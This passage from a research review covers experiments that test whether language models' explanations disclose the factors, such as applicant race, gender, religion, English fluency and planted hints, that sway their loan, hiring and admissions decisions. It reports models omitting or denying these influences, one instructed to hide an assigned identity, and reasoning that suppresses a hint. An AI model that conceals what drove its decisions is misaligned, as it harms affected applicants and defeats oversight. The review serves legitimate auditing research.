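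In the loan experiment, even an ICC of 0.05 would mean that the effects of different names had a standard deviation of about 7 points around an average of 3, so some names would have the opposite effect. A much smaller ICC still matters when the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the questions of a benchmark into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. The median ICC was 0.001, which nearly doubled the required sample. For one pair of models, whose difference came mainly from certain subjects, the ICC was 0.036, and the required sample rose from 432 questions to 13,621.

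Karvonen and Marks averaged their results over four prompts with instructions not to discriminate. Their error bars combine the standard errors of the four results, so they reflect uncertainty about the average for those four prompts, but not how much a fifth prompt might differ. For example, if four prompts had effects of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, each with a standard error of 1 point, the average effect for those four would be 5 points, give or take 1. The estimate for similar prompts in general would be 5 points, give or take about 4.

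The simplest valid analysis for a general claim is to calculate one net effect for each name, then test whether the average of those effects differs from zero. With 40 names, the sample size is 40, however many files the researcher used.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A budget of 2,000 model calls buys 1,000 pairs, and the researcher can spread them over files, names, wordings and repeated runs. If these sources of variation simply add up, the variance of the estimated net effect is:

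V(files)/F + V(names)/C + V(wordings)/W + noise rate/N

Each V is the variance of the factor's effect across files, names or wordings, F, C and W are how many of each the experiment includes, and N is the total number of pairs. Take the loan experiment with a noise rate of 4 percent, where the effect on individual files had a standard deviation of about 24 points. Assume also that the effect varies by 2 points between names and by 2 points between wordings:

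| Files | Names | Wordings | Pairs per file | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2.6 points |

All four designs use the same amount of compute. McNemar's test on the design with one name would give a standard error of only 1.0 points, which is too small because the data contain no information about how results would differ with other names. The best design gives each file a randomly chosen name and wording, with the same wording for both versions of the file. Repeating each file ten times is much worse because it leaves only 100 files to average over.

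Repeating runs more than is needed to measure the noise rate is worthwhile if new pairs are expensive, for example because someone has to check each edit by hand. If preparing a pair costs as much as c model calls, the best number of runs for each version is the square root of (noise rate × c)/(2 × V(files)). In the loan experiment, with c = 20, this gives two or three runs.

Varying several factors at once can also reduce the number of calls, because each decision provides information about all of them. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) gives methods for calculating the sample sizes of such experiments. Testing whether factors interact requires many more pairs. For example, testing whether a female name has a different effect for nursing and engineering jobs takes about four times as many pairs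 as testing for an overall effect of the same size, because the comparison subtracts two estimates that each use half the data.

### When an experiment finds nothing

A result that is not significant means little unless the reader knows how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Solving the approximate sample-size formula for the effect size gives the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.80 × √(D/n) at 80 percent power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to a comparison of two methods for choosing which video frames a model is given to answer questions. Of 200 questions, the model got 18 right only with one method and 17 right only with the other. The difference was half a percentage point, while the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 6 points, so either method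 could be several points better.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports the minimum detectable effects for an experiment that changed the characteristics of simulated survey respondents, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences. With 100 pairs, the minimum was 0.28 for a single test and 0.50 after correction for many tests. Changing a respondent's education had an effect of 0.59, but changing gender had an effect of only 0.12, which the paper recommends reading as directional. Even the direction is uncertain, because in a single comparison with 100 pairs, an effect of 0.12 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Detecting it reliably would take about 545 pairs, before any correction for many tests.

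A researcher who wants to claim that a factor makes no meaningful difference needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 2 points, then tests whether the data rule out any effect larger than that in either direction. This can be done by checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −2 and 2.

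Establishing equivalence takes many pairs. If the true effect is zero and 10 percent of pairs are discordant, 80 percent power requires about 950 pairs for a margin of 3 points, 2,140 for 2 points and 8,560 for 1 point. The margin should depend on the consequences, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the data. For a lender with 100,000 applicants from the affected group, a 1-point effect changes the number of approvals by 1,000.

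Arcuschin and colleagues had 1,336 résumés for their hiring experiment. With 50 factors, a Bonferroni correction and a discordance rate of 10 percent, that many résumés can reliably reveal effects of about 3.6 points or more. Most of the hiring effects they report are smaller than this, so other models may well have similar effects that the experiment missed. An "n.s." in their results tables is also not evidence that a model ignores a factor, because it can mean either that the effect fell short of significance or that the method never proposed the factor for that model.

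## Checking whether the explanation cites the factor

After finding that a factor shifts a model's decisions, the researcher checks whether the model's explanations cite it. The first tests of this kind used planted cues. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with hints pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's remark about which answer they thought was right. Models of that time argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025).

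Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for words that changed a model's answer when inserted into the question. In one case, a small model judged that "a tall person in a suit" could fit a description of a man in a black suit. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered that the two contradicted each other and explained that "a man is not a tall person". When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation left out the inserted words 49 to 58 percent of the time on sentence comparisons and 74 to 88 percent on two sets of common-sense problems. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence, but the researchers assumed that this was rare.

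In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

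Young repeated the exercise on 12 models with downloadable weights. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models disclosed a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The difference may be due to Young's more explicit hints, a more lenient judge, or changes to the model between the two studies.

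*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests are becoming less useful for the newest models, which often ignore the hints. When a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for its explanation to disclose.

### Hints and ordinary details

A planted hint recommends a specific answer, so if the model switches to that answer, the hint is the likely cause even in a single case. Chua and Evans's cues made reasoning models switch about 10 to 30 percent of the time, while chance and sensitivity to wording caused switches only 1 to 5 percent of the time. A hint also stands out from the question, and it is easy to explain why someone might follow it.

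A high disclosure rate for hints is weak evidence that a model will also disclose the influence of an applicant's name. Unlike a hint, a name belongs in the file and doesn't recommend a decision. Its effect may be only a few percentage points, so we can rarely say that it decided a particular case. A model may also have learned that it is acceptable to cite a professor but not an applicant's religion.

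Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the advantage of reasoning models carries over to loan applications by comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected its decisions often enough to count as disclosed, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct cited 104 of 107, so each left three undisclosed. The comparison is coarse because it counts factors rather than responses, but it shows no sign of the large gap that Chua and Evans found with hints.

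### Five ways to respond to a factor

An explanation can do more than cite a factor or leave it out. Suppose a sentence about belonging to a mosque raises a model's approval rate, and a researcher reads 100 explanations from pairs where the decision flipped. The counts below are invented.

| Response | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The explanation discusses only income and debts. | 40 |
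| Repetition | "The applicant belongs to a mosque and earns $80,000." | 25 |
| Reason | "Ties to a religious community suggest stability, which tips the balance." | 10 |
| Dismissal | "Religion is not relevant to creditworthiness." | 15 |
| Denial | "The applicant's religion did not affect my decision." | 10 |

If religion influenced the decision, a denial that it counted is false, but a dismissal can still be true because it is a claim about what should count, not what did.

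If any mention counts as disclosure, the disclosure rate in this example is 60 percent. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count explanations that only repeat the factor, but do count those that dismiss it, which gives 35 percent. Chua and Evans require the model to describe how the cue affected its answer, which gives 10 percent. With a cutoff of 30 percent, religion would be an omitted factor only under the last rule.

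Counting dismissal as disclosure makes sense if the aim is to alert a reviewer, who at least learns that the model detected the applicant's religion. But it also credits the model for a misleading reassurance that the factor didn't matter. Arcuschin and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. Their definition counts dismissal as citing the factor, but their discussion of limitations treats it as a detection error when the method drops an applicant's heritage as a factor because Grok 4.1 Fast called it irrelevant.

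Betley and colleagues sort explanations into those with an admission of bias, a mention of possible bias, no mention of bias, or a denial of bias. The denial category matters because they found claims of neutrality from Claude models whose estimates shifted. Reporting each category separately lets readers apply their own definition of citing the factor.

The choice of method makes a large difference in real data. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied different methods to the same 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. One method used a keyword search, and a panel of three models judged any response where the search found nothing. By this method, 82.6 percent of responses disclosed the hint. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason, and the figure was 69.7 percent. For hints from a professor, the figures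 were 97.3 and 53.9 percent. Of the responses to those professor hints, 883 counted as disclosure only under the first method and 2 only under the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other.

In many of these disagreements, the model noted the professor's suggestion, then said it had analysed the question carefully and reached the same answer. Every response in this dataset came from a model that had given a different answer without the hint, so the claim to have reached the answer independently is probably false in most cases. That makes such a response closer to a denial than to a disclosure, though Young considers both verdicts defensible.

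### Keywords, people and model judges

A keyword search takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't tell whether an explanation gives the factor as a reason or only repeats it. A search for "income", for example, would match nearly every loan decision. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, so searching for "Muslim" would not find "the applicant's faith community".

People can apply the intended distinction, although they don't always agree. To validate their method, Arcuschin and colleagues took 100 responses from the three tasks, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each cited a given factor. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

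κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One annotator found a citation in 37 percent of the responses and the other in 48 percent, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.74 implies that they agreed on about 87 of the 100 responses.

The researchers then compared eight model judges with the human consensus. Kappa ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o to 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini. Two judges agreed with the consensus slightly more than the humans agreed with each other, which can happen because a consensus removes some individual errors. GPT-5-mini, the judge used in the main experiments, had a kappa of 0.67 and was right 84 percent of the time. It was wrong on 10 percent of the responses that the humans found clear and 33 percent of those they found ambiguous.

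The judge's published scores imply that it wrongly reported a citation in 13 responses and missed a citation in 3. Judges often treated a passing reference to a loan's purpose or an applicant's education as a reason for the decision. They were more likely to miss a preference for a field of study or for applicants who were the first in their family to attend college. Wrongly reported citations make a model look more open than it is, so this judge will more often discard a factor that the explanation omitted than flag one that it cited.

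The same error rates don't apply everywhere, because the researchers deliberately included many responses of both kinds. If those rates did apply to Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the citation rate would rise only from 12.4 to about 14 percent.

A judge's accuracy can be misleading when few explanations cite the factor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a judge that agreed with their labels 80 percent of the time. But 36 percent of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found 31 percent of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16 percent of the explanations disclosed the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 84 percent of the time. The kappa of the judge they used would be about 0.2. The researchers repeated two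 of their analyses on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### The 30 percent threshold

Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor omitted if the explanations cite it in no more than 30 percent of discordant pairs. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because the judge could then keep a factor from being called omitted by wrongly reporting a single citation. In their formal definition, a pair counts as citing the factor if either of its explanations does. This matters when an edit deletes a sentence, because a model can hardly be expected to discuss a sentence that isn't in the file.

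They also apply the threshold before testing, skipping any factor that more than 30 percent of responses to the unedited files already cite. This saves model calls, but it can exclude a factor that many explanations leave out. For example, they dropped years of industry experience because 33 percent of responses cited it, although two-thirds did not give it as a reason.

The exact threshold affects few results. Among 1,926 combinations of factor and model, 42 percent had citation rates of at most 10 percent on the unedited files, and 36 percent had rates above 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would have removed another 7 percent of the combinations, and raising it to 40 percent would have kept another 5 percent. On discordant pairs, only 8 percent of the combinations had rates between 20 and 40 percent.

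### Flips that the factor did not cause

The citation rate has another weakness, which a better judge would not fix. Some decisions flip by chance, and in those cases the explanation should not be faulted for leaving out the factor, because the factor made no difference.

In the invented loan experiment, 100 of the 1,000 pairs were discordant, with 65 in the factor's favour and 35 against it. If the model gives different decisions on 8 percent of files when given the same version twice, about 80 pairs would have been discordant without any edit.

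To estimate how many flips the factor caused, assume that it never hurts an applicant. The 35 flips against it must then be due to chance, and chance should produce about as many in its favour. That leaves 30 pairs in which the factor made the difference. (The remaining 70 are fewer than the 80 in the control because the factor settles some decisions that would otherwise have been close.)

A model that cites the factor when, and only when, it made the difference would have a citation rate of 30 percent. A model that left the factor out in half of those cases would have a rate of 15 percent. Both rates are within the limit for an omitted factor, although the first model has omitted nothing.

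The religion result looks weaker in this light. Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 92 more applicants from minority religions, out of roughly 350 discordant pairs. If the preference never worked in the other direction, religion made the difference in only about 26 percent of those pairs, so even a model that cited religion every time it made the difference would have stayed below the threshold. The 12.4 percent is a share of responses, so as many as 25 percent of pairs could include a citation of religion if no pair had it in both responses. That is close to the rate expected from a model that always disclosed religion's influence.

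The ethnicity result is much stronger. The same model approved about 89 more minority applicants in 1,490 pairs. Even if a quarter of all pairs had been discordant, ethnicity would have made the difference in about 24 percent of those pairs, yet only 1.7 percent of the responses cited it.

Researchers can often tell whether the explanations disclose the factor's influence without more model calls, by comparing how often they cite the factor for flips in each direction. In the loan experiment, explanations that disclosed it fully would cite the factor in 30 of the 65 pairs that favoured it, or 46 percent, and in none of the other 35. If the citation rate is equally low in both groups, the explanations are not tracking the factor's influence.

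A more direct solution is to rerun the discordant pairs. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in an experiment without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether one place is south of another and then the same question with the places swapped. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 99 percent of the time, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. With the places swapped, it still answered "no" 63 percent of the time, and in one response argued that places so far apart can't be meaningfully compared. Among eight models with low rates of such contradictions, an average of 76 percent of the flagged pairs still counted as contradictory after many more runs. The rest had probably looked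 inconsistent by chance.

In a loan experiment, the researcher would submit both versions of each discordant file perhaps 20 times, then read the explanations for files whose two versions have clearly different approval rates. The explanations should come from a fresh set of runs, so that the researcher doesn't use the same chance results both to select files and to judge them.

### What silence can mean

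Even an omission that survives these checks doesn't show why the model left the factor out. The model may be concealing the influence, it may have no reliable way to detect what influenced it, or the explanation may be a short account of a process with far more influences than anyone would list.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because it compresses a computation spread across the whole network. Their paper's title is a response to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns that such explanations can mislead.

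They also tested whether a model would mention a hint if it gave more explanations. They sampled each response up to 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability was close to 90 percent with 16 explanations. But a model that mentions the hint only 13 percent of the time would reach the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and a loan officer who reads one of its explanations would usually see no mention of the hint. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, additional samples made little difference in the smaller models, so incompleteness that more samples would fix can't account for all the omissions.

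Another test examines whether the written reasoning affects the answer. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention the hint. They then gave the model this reasoning with the original question, but without the hint. If the hinted answer became more probable, the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this happened in every combination of model and dataset in their main experiment.

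This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't show that a reader could learn from the reasoning why the model reached that answer. In the janitor's loan case, the doubts about an "exceptionally high" income may well have caused the rejection. The credit officer would still not know that those doubts appeared only when the file listed the applicant as Caucasian.

Training experiments provide some evidence on whether models can identify what influenced them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reporting that a cue had changed their answer when it had, and for not reporting this when it hadn't, so a model couldn't succeed by citing the cue every time. The training raised a monitor's score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points, which suggests that some models can learn to report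 influences they previously left out. The improvement didn't extend to cues that argued against an answer, so the models had not acquired a general ability to explain their answers.

Ordinary training may also discourage disclosure, even without any intention to hide something. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score responses in the role of a reward model, which rates a model's outputs during training. GPT-4o gave higher scores to explanations that didn't mention the cue. An invented argument looks more competent than an admission such as "I should respect the professor's choice" to a judge that sees only the response, even when both support the same answer. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that companies use.

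The clearest sign of selective reporting comes from comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer. In Young's experiment, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but answers may also omit the hint because they are meant to be shorter than the reasoning. In either case, someone who read only the answer would usually have seen no mention of the hint.

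Omitting a factor from the explanation harms oversight equally whether the cause is deception, brevity or the model's inability to identify what influenced it. The cause matters more when a bank tries to fix the problem. Asking for a fuller explanation might help if the original was brief, but not if the model can't identify the influence.

The researcher also needs the complete reasoning to establish an omission. Companies often provide only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, and Betley and colleagues had to use summaries for most of their tests of such models. If a summary mentions the factor, the original probably did too, but if the factor is missing, the researcher can't tell from the summary alone whether the original mentioned it. Truncating the reasoning creates the same uncertainty. Young's panel of judges saw only the first 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, roughly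 1,000 tokens, although most of the models typically wrote more than that.

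## Automating the search for unknown factors

In every experiment so far, someone had to suggest the factor first. Race and gender are obvious candidates, but few people would think to test whether a loan officer prefers a formal tone. Two methods published in 2026 use models to find factors instead. One lists candidate factors and tests each on a whole set of files. The other looks for odd responses and edits the prompt until it finds a cause.

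### Starting from a list

Arcuschin and colleagues need only a set of files and the ability to query the model. Their program sorts the files into ten clusters by content and picks three from each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reads these 30 files and lists factors that could sway the decision. In the prompt, the researchers describe the decision-makers as people who may be biased or dishonest, and ask especially for factors that should not matter. For each factor, o3 also writes the two editing instructions and a short guide for the judge that looks for the factor in the explanations.

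o3 isn't shown the target model's decisions, so it can't pick factors because they match those decisions by chance. Picking factors that way would make the later tests too likely to find an effect. The drawback is that o3 has to propose factors that might matter without evidence from the model's behaviour.

Across hiring, loans and university admissions, o3 proposed 647 factors. Another model removed 91 near-duplicates, and the check on the quality of the edits then removed 235 of the remaining 556. The check removed 65 percent of the factors in hiring but only 20 percent in loans, because it is hard to change one thing about a résumé without changing others. It removed age, seniority and school prestige from the hiring experiment, so their absence from the results is not evidence that the models ignore them.

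The remaining factors go through these steps for each model:

1. The judge reads the model's explanations for 200 unedited files and drops any factor that more than 30 percent of them cite.
2. The model decides both versions of 200 files, 20 from each cluster.
3. The judge reads the explanations for the pairs where the decision flipped, and again drops any factor that more than 30 percent of them cite.
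4. McNemar's test and the stopping rules pick out the clear effects and drop the factors with almost no chance of becoming significant.
5. The undecided factors go back to step 2 with a larger batch, until the files run out.

When Gemma 3 27B made loan decisions, the procedure started with 152 factors. It removed 77 in the first step and 55 in the third because the model's explanations cited them. Another 16 showed too little effect, which left four to report. Of the 132 factors removed for being cited, 54 were dropped after a single batch. Usually only 5 to 20 percent of pairs are discordant, so that batch provides about 10 to 40 flipped pairs per factor. Because the judge tends to find citations where there are none, the procedure probably lost some real omissions here.

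The search excludes many of the factors with the largest effects because they appear in the model's explanations. In hiring, an address in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and signs of a willingness to learn raised it by 18. The explanations cited both factors every time.

### What the search found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 omitted factors, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 points, averaging 3.4. Many of these factors are different edits that test for the same preference. The table groups those together and shows how many of the seven models had each preference. A dash means the method reported no such factor.

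| Preference for | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicants | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fluent English | – | 3 | – |
| Formal tone | – | 2 | – |
| Minority religion | – | 1 | – |
| Spanish | 1 | – | – |

Race and gender were already obvious factors to test, so finding them again suggests that the method works. The last four rows are a better argument for automating the search, although in most of the cases where the explanation didn't cite religion, the decision may have flipped by chance.

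The preference for fluent English is harder to dismiss. In one pair, Li Wei, a dental hygienist in Charlotte with a credit score of 584, asked to borrow $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with grammatical errors, with the explanation that the credit score was "simply too low". It approved the flawless version, and its explanation cited her small debts and stable profession. Flawless applications did 3.5 points better over 2,191 pairs, and only 1.0 percent of the flipped responses cited the quality of the English. Errors can suggest carelessness as well as a second language, so the result doesn't show which the model reacted to.

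In an admissions task, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same application under two names. The student had perfect grades, an SAT score of 1130 and a lawn care business. The model rejected Christopher Taylor, calling the SAT score a "significant hurdle", but admitted Christina Taylor, suggesting that the score might not fully reflect her potential. Across 1,290 pairs, female applicants did 4.3 points better than male applicants.

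The published 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero for only 35 of the 52 effects (67 percent), because the Agresti-Caffo method used to calculate them ignores the pairing. For example, GPT-4.1's 3.0-point preference for women in hiring has a published interval from −0.3 to 6.2 points. But this effect passed McNemar's test, which even at the study's most lenient threshold (p = 0.0016) requires an effect about 3.2 standard errors from zero, so a paired interval would be no wider than about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

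Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest omitted factors, and none in admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this to its openness about demographics. In admissions, it cited applicants' likely minority status in 67.5 percent of its explanations for unedited files, compared with 6.0 percent for GPT-4.1. But openness explains only about half of the difference. Of the 30 factors that the method flagged in at least one other model, it flagged 3 in Grok. Grok cited 13 of the other 27 too often for them to count as omissions, and the remaining 14 either did not reach significance or were never tested.

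The paper also concludes that Grok has the same underlying preferences as the other models and only mentions them more. The experiment can't establish this for factors the first step removed, because Grok never judged the edited files for those factors. In admissions, that step removed 87 percent of the factors.

### Planting preferences to see whether the search finds them

To check the method against known answers, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour one side or the other for each of 20 factors from the loan experiment, and either to hide the preference or to discuss it openly. This made 80 test cases. The method reported 34 of the 40 hidden preferences (85 percent), all with the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the judge mistook related words for citations of the factor.

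This test is easier than the real search because the secret instructions told the model to always approve one group and reject the other, which should produce effects far larger than 3 points. The planted factors also came from o3's own list, so the test can't show how often o3 fails to propose a factor that matters.

In a related experiment, one added instruction was enough to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from disclosing an influence on its answers. When the model was told to answer as a radical Republican, its rate of agreement with a set of political statements rose by 32 points, and it cited the assigned identity 48 percent of the time. When it was also told to hide the identity, it never cited it, and the shift in its answers grew to 39 points.

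Repeating a search helps detect small effects. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for factors in Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions five times with different random seeds. All five runs found a gender preference, four found preferences for fluent English and a formal tone, and two found a preference for minority ethnicity. Whenever more than one run found a preference, its direction was the same. If a single run has a 40 percent chance of finding a preference like the one for minority ethnicity, three runs would all miss it about a fifth of the time. The factors a search finds are therefore fairly trustworthy, but it may miss others that matter.

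A longer list of candidate factors makes small effects even easier to miss. In a separate search with 281 factors, Gemma 2 9B approved female loan applicants 2.2 percentage points more often (p = 0.003) and African American applicants 1.8 percentage points more often (p = 0.002). Neither effect counted as significant, because testing that many factors lowered the p-value threshold to 0.00018. Both would have been significant in an experiment with ten factors.

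The main search cost about $5,043 in model calls, or $97 per reported effect. The table contains 31 distinct combinations of model, task and preference, so the cost per distinct finding is about $163. Most of the money paid for the target models' answers to edited files.

### Starting from an odd response

Many behaviours are too specific for anyone to put on a list. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduce a method called CHIVE that begins with the behaviour and works back to its cause. It uses ordinary conversations instead of yes-or-no decisions, and has four steps:

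1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus proposes causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
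4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

Fixing the question before the experiments begin prevents Opus from redefining the behaviour to fit its explanation. It also makes the rates comparable across edits.

One investigation began with a programming mistake. A user asked Gemma 3 27B about an animation script with a function called *randomNum(max, min)*, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by *max*, rounds down and adds *min*. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a range that stopped near *max*, such as 2 to 9, even though it had described each step of the arithmetic correctly. After Opus renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Further edits narrowed down the cause:

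| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with *max* and *min* | 87% |
| *upper* and *lower* | 57% |
| *a* and *min* | 17% |
| *max* and *offset* | 7% |
| *a* and *b* | 3% |
| Original names, function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |

Changing either name removes most of the errors, so neither name causes them by itself. Together, the names suggest a range, which influences the model's answer more than the arithmetic does. The surrounding script makes no difference.

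Karvonen and colleagues ran most of their investigations with the models' reasoning off, but repeated the procedure on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. They found cases where the reasoning left out the main cause of a choice. One prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

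Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. The model planned the timeline's events in its reasoning, but in 27 of the 30 cases it didn't discuss how to portray Wilson. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses portrayed the peace-seeking leader. The model's knowledge of the real man had apparently overridden the request. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cause in both cases, because the reasoning gave a misleading reason in the first and none in the second. The researchers chose these examples by hand and don't estimate how common such cases are.

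### Judging explanations by what they predict

Even good experiments can lead to a wrong or incomplete explanation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on a changed input, a measure called counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Potts trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

This standard handles some cases better than counting citations does. Suppose a model's explanation describes an applicant's religion as irrelevant. A reader would predict that changing the religion won't change the decision. If the decision does change, the explanation fails the standard even though it mentions religion. An explanation that repeats the applicant's religion without connecting it to the decision doesn't help the reader make this prediction.

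Karvonen and colleagues built a test by turning each investigation into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because Opus had chosen to test those causes.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. For 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.814 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of true claims above false ones. Adding tools that read Gemma's internal activity didn't help. Claude scored 0.810 with a tool that answers questions about that activity, 0.808 with one that describes it in ordinary language, and 0.812 with one that breaks it down into labelled features. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either,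 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the one that produces descriptions, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools picked up relevant information, but for claims where the edit really changed the behaviour, their descriptions stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. The descriptions could also mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals but the user hadn't named a channel, so it filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. The same word appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The descriptions of Gemma's internal activity were full of references to famous streamers, which led Opus to conclude that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

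This result applies only to tools that read internal activity without changing it. Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal activity in their earlier experiment with historically Black colleges, and the preference shrank. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the tools are supposed to predict.

Arguably, these tools are more useful for suggesting causes than for choosing between them. The researchers took four published cases in which a tool had supposedly revealed an unexpected cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four cases aren't many, but they suggest that once someone has noticed a strange behaviour, finding a plausible cause may be easier than working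 out which one is right.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Since counterfactual experiments have measurable outcomes, researchers can also use them as training data. Hase and Potts rewarded a model when its reasoning let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. If the reasoning failed this test, the first model rewrote it to state what had influenced the answer, and was then trained on the rewritten version.

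This training produced the 35-point gain on planted hints. On sentence comparisons, it raised a monitor's detection rate from 12 to 87 percent, while false alarms stayed below 3 percent. In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and presented this as its own judgement. After training, it still deferred to her, but did so openly. It explained why eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before.

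For general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on hints also didn't help with general changes, or vice versa. This is discouraging for hiring and lending, where the omitted factors are ordinary details in an applicant's file.

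Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training on the varied experiments that CHIVE produces. They showed two Qwen models their own earlier responses along with claims about edits, nearly 37,000 for one model and just over 40,000 for the other, and trained them to answer whether each edit would change the behaviour. On new claims, both came close to matching Opus 4.8. The training also helped with hints, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes" when asked whether removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82 percent of the cases where the verdict would change and 9 percent of those where it would not. The larger model still rarely reported any influence, and recognised only 11 percent of the true cases.

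A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. This suggests that training taught both models facts about Qwen's habits, rather than teaching Qwen to introspect.

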